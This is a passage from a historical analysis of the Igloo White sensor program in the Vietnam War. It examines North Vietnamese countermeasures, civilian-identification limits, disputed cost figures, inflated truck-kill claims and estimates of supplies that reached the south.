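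North Vietnamese troops also attacked the sensors. Prisoners and defectors told interrogators that they had orders to burn the sensors, stab them with bayonets or jam them upside down into the ground. Near a suspected sensor, they were to walk slowly, whisper only important messages and cut firewood instead of snapping it. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* points out that these precautions suited microphones better than vibration detectors, and that the men did not seem to know that tilting a sensor far enough would switch it off. But these prisoners and defectors were all foot soldiers, and truck units, who had more reason to learn about the ADSID, may have understood it better.

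According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese also tried to mislead the Americans by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in trees, presumably to fool devices that detected human scent. They built dummy truck parks with wooden or canvas vehicles, and put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that a burning wreck would look like a truck that had just been hit.

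The microphones sometimes recorded an attack from beginning to end, as on the truck-park tape that Dickson described. Such recordings were probably uncommon. In 1971, technicians who switched on microphones at random found trucks only 6 percent of the time. When they waited for a signal from a nearby engine detector, the figure rose to 50 percent. Even a clear recording could not show what a strike had destroyed, because bombs and exploding cargo sounded too similar to tell apart easily. Task Force Alpha considered this kind of evidence but never recorded it as confirmed damage.

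### Soldiers or civilians?

In July 1970, Senator Proxmire objected that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. That November, Major General John Deane more or less conceded the point to a Senate subcommittee. He said the only way he knew to identify an enemy by sensor was to hear voices over a microphone and work out from the conversation whose side the speakers were on. Otherwise, commanders had to use their judgment and their knowledge of where friendly forces were. Deane thought the commanders he had known would not fire "if they had doubts."

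Deane's answer is more convincing for a base in South Vietnam, where a commander knew the area and could send a patrol to look, than for a road in Laos. At Nakhon Phanom, the team could check whether a signal came from a moving truck, but a vibration detector could not show who was in the truck or walking nearby. The Air Force had good reason to think that most trucks on the trail at night were carrying North Vietnamese supplies. But Laotians also lived in the region, and some worked on the trail as laborers. When nobody could locate a truck exactly, a cluster bomb dropped to cover the zone would also hit anyone else there.

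## What did the system cost, and did it stop the trucks?

The sensor program was hard to price because it had no budget line of its own. The money was in the services' budgets, the Defense Communications Planning Group controlled it, and the contractors ranged from IBM and Raytheon to Dorsett Electronics of Tulsa, Oklahoma. McNamara had given President Johnson an estimate of about $1 billion in a secret memo, but the Oregon Daily Emerald article joked that the program had no cost estimate to overrun.

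The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems* (1971) that the planning group had centrally managed the sensors' development, production and purchase. The article's further complaint, that there was no central office to question, was therefore wrong about the sensors. It was fairer about the electronic battlefield as a whole, because the services were also developing computers and night-vision equipment outside the group's control.

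### The rival totals

In 1970, Senator Proxmire said the electronic battlefield had already cost more than $2 billion. John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that it had cost no more than $1.685 billion and promised answers to Proxmire's questions. A subcommittee of Howard Cannon, the chairman, Barry Goldwater and Daniel Inouye took up the subject. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971) dates the closed hearings to November 18, 19 and 24, 1970. The subcommittee concluded that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, though the Pentagon had not yet spent it all.

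The hearings were friendly. Before the first witness spoke, Goldwater said the system might be "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder." A general described a base in South Vietnam whose defenders killed about 78 attackers in one night. Most of the testimony that the Oregon Daily Emerald quoted came from places like this, where soldiers could go out in the morning and see what they had hit, so it was poor evidence of how well the system worked against trucks in Laos.

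The GAO audit helps explain why the totals differed. It put the planning group's program at $1.4 billion for fiscal years 1967 to 1970, plus $219.7 million for 1971, or about $1.6 billion in all. Stennis's figure is close to this, so he was probably counting the same program. The $3.25 billion must have covered more. In a letter to Proxmire, who had requested the audit, GAO said its total included only the sensors, surveillance systems and related munitions that the group had developed for Southeast Asia. It excluded Army data systems such as TACFIRE, which was meant to direct artillery, and other intelligence equipment such as night-observation devices. The subcommittee had presumably counted some of these. It is unclear what Proxmire's original $2 billion covered.

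People were therefore arguing about the cost of a system they had not defined. Forecasts were even less reliable. *Business Week* suggested an eventual cost of $20 billion. The Army called that figure "without credence" but did not offer a full estimate of its own.

### A billion dollars a year?

Later writers often put the cost of Igloo White at about $1 billion a year. Gizmodo, for example, describes spending at that rate from 1968 to 1973 on a "computer-powered initiative". If the figure refers to the sensors, relay aircraft and computers, it is almost certainly wrong.

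GAO's figure of $219.7 million for fiscal 1971 covered every service and included munitions and the sensors that troops used in South Vietnam. The Air Force's share was $117.8 million, but only $40 million of it was for operations and maintenance. About half of that $40 million went to the EC-121 relay planes and the F-4s, and another $11.1 million went to the Infiltration Surveillance Center and related ground stations.

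These figures leave out military pay. Officials estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 Americans in Southeast Asia were working directly on the sensor programs in October 1970. Even at a generous $20,000 each, their pay would have added no more than $60 million, bringing the total to less than $300 million.

The cost of the bombing is closer to the billion dollars. In *Air War in SE Asia* (1993), a collection of his studies, the Air Force analyst Gilster calculated that the bombing cost $18.3 million a week in the campaign that began in October 1970. Some later accounts give $18.2 million, which comes to about $946 million over 52 weeks. Writers have probably confused the cost of the bombing with the cost of the system that helped to direct it, although McNamara's 1966 estimate of about $1 billion for the whole barrier may also have contributed to the figure.

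The $946 million figure is too low even for the bombing alone, because Gilster's weekly cost covered fighters and gunships but left out the B-52s and support aircraft. With those included, the campaign cost $1.094 billion in less than nine months.

The sensors themselves were cheap by comparison. According to GAO, an ADSID cost $32.20 for each day it worked in 1968 and $16.10 in 1970, because prices had fallen and batteries lasted longer. *The War against Trucks* gives these later prices for a single sensor:

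| Sensor | Price |
|---|---|
| ADSID (vibration) | $619 |
| ACOUSID (vibration and sound) | $1,452 |
| Engine detector | $2,997 |

Aircraft dropped roughly 20,000 sensors in Laos during the program. If every one had cost as much as an engine detector, the total would have been about $60 million, enough to pay for a little over three weeks of bombing at Gilster's rate. The sensors could therefore have been worth the money as a source of intelligence even if the bombing was not.

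### Counting trucks

The Air Force judged the bombing mainly by the number of trucks it hit. Gilster gives these estimates for the four dry-season campaigns, with the supplies that entered Laos from North Vietnam and the supplies that came out at the other end:

| Dry season | Trucks "destroyed or damaged" | Tons entering Laos | Tons reaching South Vietnam or Cambodia | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
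| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 45,000 | 8,500 | 19% |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 54,000 | 19,000 | 35% |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 61,000 | 7,000 | 11% |
| 1971–72 | 10,000 | 31,000 | 5,000 | 16% |

The truck figures came from aircrews' reports, and "damaged" meant only that a weapon had hit the truck. Gilster cites statistical estimates that about 60 percent of the trucks in these reports no longer worked. A repaired truck could appear in the count again a week later, and so could a wreck that the North Vietnamese had set up as a decoy.

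In April 1971, the staff of a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee wrote that most American officials did not take the truck totals seriously, and that even Air Force officers generally cut them by about 30 percent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut them by 75 percent. For 1970–71, a 30 percent cut leaves 14,000 trucks and a 75 percent cut leaves 5,000. The magazine calls the 75 percent cut arbitrary, so the 5,000 figure is not a measurement either.

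The Senate staff also pointed out that the Air Force's latest annual total was far higher than the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the total could exceed the number of trucks in the country at any one time. North Vietnam kept importing trucks, and the total included trucks that survived.

The claims are harder to believe given the number of trucks on the trail. Intelligence analysts thought there were only 2,500 to 3,000 in Laos during the 1970 and 1971 dry seasons. Aircrews would have had to hit a fleet of that size about seven times over in one season. If 60 percent of the hits disabled a truck, North Vietnam would have lost 12,000 trucks and replaced the whole fleet at least four times. The Defense Intelligence Agency had the same problem with its own lower estimates. When it put its estimated truck losses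 for 1969 into a computer model, the North Vietnamese ran out of trucks 14 times in the model.

The best defense of the Air Force comes from one of its historians, Eduard Mark, in *Aerial Interdiction* (1994). He found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. Mark thought this showed that the claims were not absurd on their face and could serve as "a basis for discussion", but he did not think it proved them.

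Even this modest defense is hard to reconcile with the figures for the earlier years. *The War against Trucks* puts North Vietnam's truck imports, for all its needs, at only about 6,000 between 1968 and 1970. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 6,428 trucks outright in the 1969–70 dry season alone. Imports rose sharply in 1971, which would bring the totals closer together, but many of the new trucks seem to have been for the 1972 offensive rather than to replace losses in Laos.

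Even if one of these totals is right, it does not show what Igloo White contributed, because the Air Force's published figures do not separate the trucks that aircraft found through sensors from the rest. The AC-130 gunship was the most effective aircraft against trucks, and it mostly found its own targets, using a low-light television camera, an infrared detector and a device called Black Crow, which could pick up a truck engine from 10 miles away. Task Force Alpha also helped some gunship crews and the planners of later strikes. To measure that help, the Air Force would have needed to compare similar nights or areas with and without sensors.

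Dividing the cost of the 1970–71 campaign by the number of trucks gives a rough price for each:

| Estimate for 1970–71 | Trucks | Bombing cost per truck |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force claim | 20,000 | $55,000 |
| After a 30 percent discount | 14,000 | $78,000 |
| After a 75 percent discount | 5,000 | $219,000 |

These prices are somewhat too high, because the costs run to the end of June 1971 and the truck count stops in April. Many of the aircraft also attacked roads, supply dumps or troops. The prices are averages for the whole campaign, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one more successful attack on a truck.

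Dickson's own view of the program's value is harder to establish. Kirkus Reviews said the devices in his book were "figuring ever more prominently in defense budgets", but did not report whether he thought Igloo White was worth the money. The two passages from Dickson in Air & Space Forces Magazine cover the project's privileges and the truck-park tape, and neither gives a cost per truck or estimates how much the bombing achieved.

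### What got through

Gilster thought truck counts were the wrong measure anyway. The campaign's stated aim was to reduce the flow of men and supplies to "the lowest possible level", so he compared the tonnage entering Laos with the tonnage leaving it about six weeks later. He estimated that the bombing in 1970–71 stopped an average of 436 truckloads a week, each of roughly four tons. At $18.3 million a week, the bombing cost about $42,000 for each truckload stopped.

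By this measure, hitting more trucks did not always mean that fewer supplies arrived. The Air Force claimed 4,000 more trucks in 1969–70 than in the previous season, but the share of supplies getting through almost doubled. North Vietnam was making an unusually large effort that winter, possibly because it expected to lose its other supply route, through the Cambodian port of Kompong Som. The much better result in 1970–71 is also hard to interpret, because South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos in February 1971, destroying supplies and forcing the North Vietnamese to use up others in the fighting.

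The tonnages were also very uncertain. Analysts estimated them from sensor readings and reports from pilots and teams watching the roads, and admitted that the results could be wrong by a factor of two. This meant they were judging the system partly by its own data. If drivers found a road with no sensors and nobody watching, their cargo did not count as getting through.

*Victory in Vietnam*, the official history of the North Vietnamese army, puts losses on the trail at only about 15 percent of supplies. Thomas Thayer, a wartime Pentagon analyst, estimated in *The Lessons of Vietnam* (1977) that more than two-thirds of the supplies sent down the trail reached the battlefields. Hanoi had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but Thayer did not, and his estimate is closer to Hanoi's than to the Air Force's.

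Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a loss. Gilster counted everything that did not come out of Laos as a success for the bombing, including supplies that the trail's own workers and soldiers used. He considered normal consumption negligible, which is doubtful because an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people ran and defended the trail. If 45,000 of them each ate a kilogram of food a day from the North, they would have used about 9,000 tons during the 1970–71 campaign, more than the 7,000 tons that reached the other end. But this explains only a small part of the gap, since with losses of 15 percent, some 52,000 of the 61,000 tons would have survived.

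Communist forces in the South also needed little from the trail, since they found most of their food locally or in Cambodia. American analysts estimated that they needed a minimum of 35 tons a day by way of Laos, mainly weapons and ammunition. Nine trucks a night, each carrying four tons, could have delivered that, and between 500 and 1,000 were moving on the trail each night. Even in 1970–71, the Air Force's best season, 7,000 tons got through, almost exactly the minimum needed for the length of the campaign.

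This helps explain how North Vietnam could launch a large conventional invasion in the spring of 1972, with tanks that had come down the trail undetected. Gilster argues that the invasion did not discredit the earlier estimates, because even a small flow of supplies will build into a large stock if the army receiving it is doing little fighting. He is probably right about the arithmetic, and some of the supplies for the northern part of the offensive came directly across the DMZ. But by his own account, the main purpose of the bombing was to keep supplies below what a sustained offensive needed. He estimates that two months of heavy fighting reduced North Vietnamese stocks by only about 10 percent, and he credits air attacks in South Vietnam, not a shortage of supplies, with stopping the invasion.

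The campaign may still have done some good. Attacks by fire, such as shelling, fell from an average of 216 a month in the 1968–69 season to 88 in 1970–71. Gilster's estimates suggest that North Vietnamese stocks were shrinking after the spring of 1970, and he speculates that this influenced when Hanoi invaded. But he found no correlation between the supplies that got through and later fighting. Hanoi may simply have chosen to fight less while American troops were leaving.

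The bombing also made North Vietnam commit tens of thousands of people and 600 to 700 anti-aircraft guns to the trail. Gilster distrusts this argument for the bombing because people who use it tend to count the cost to the enemy and forget the cost to the United States. North Vietnam's allies also paid for many of the replacements. He concludes that the effect on the communists' ability to fight was "negative but within the range of North Vietnamese tolerance."

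Seymour Deitchman, who helped write the 1966 Jason report, was more positive. In a 2008 article, he argued that the system, "although not totally successful, significantly affected the course of the war". Deitchman knew the project well, but he was also defending his own idea. His claim is easier to accept for Khe Sanh than for the trail. In Laos, the sensors clearly affected how the Air Force fought, but there is much less evidence that they changed what North Vietnam could do.

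GAO had already concluded in 1971 that an objective evaluation was "not feasible". It thought the sensors had probably saved some American lives and reduced the number of troops needed for particular missions, but it could not say how many. It found no sign that they would lower the total number of people the armed forces needed, the reduction Westmoreland had promised two years earlier. Because the evidence did not settle whether to buy more, GAO left that decision to the administration and Congress.
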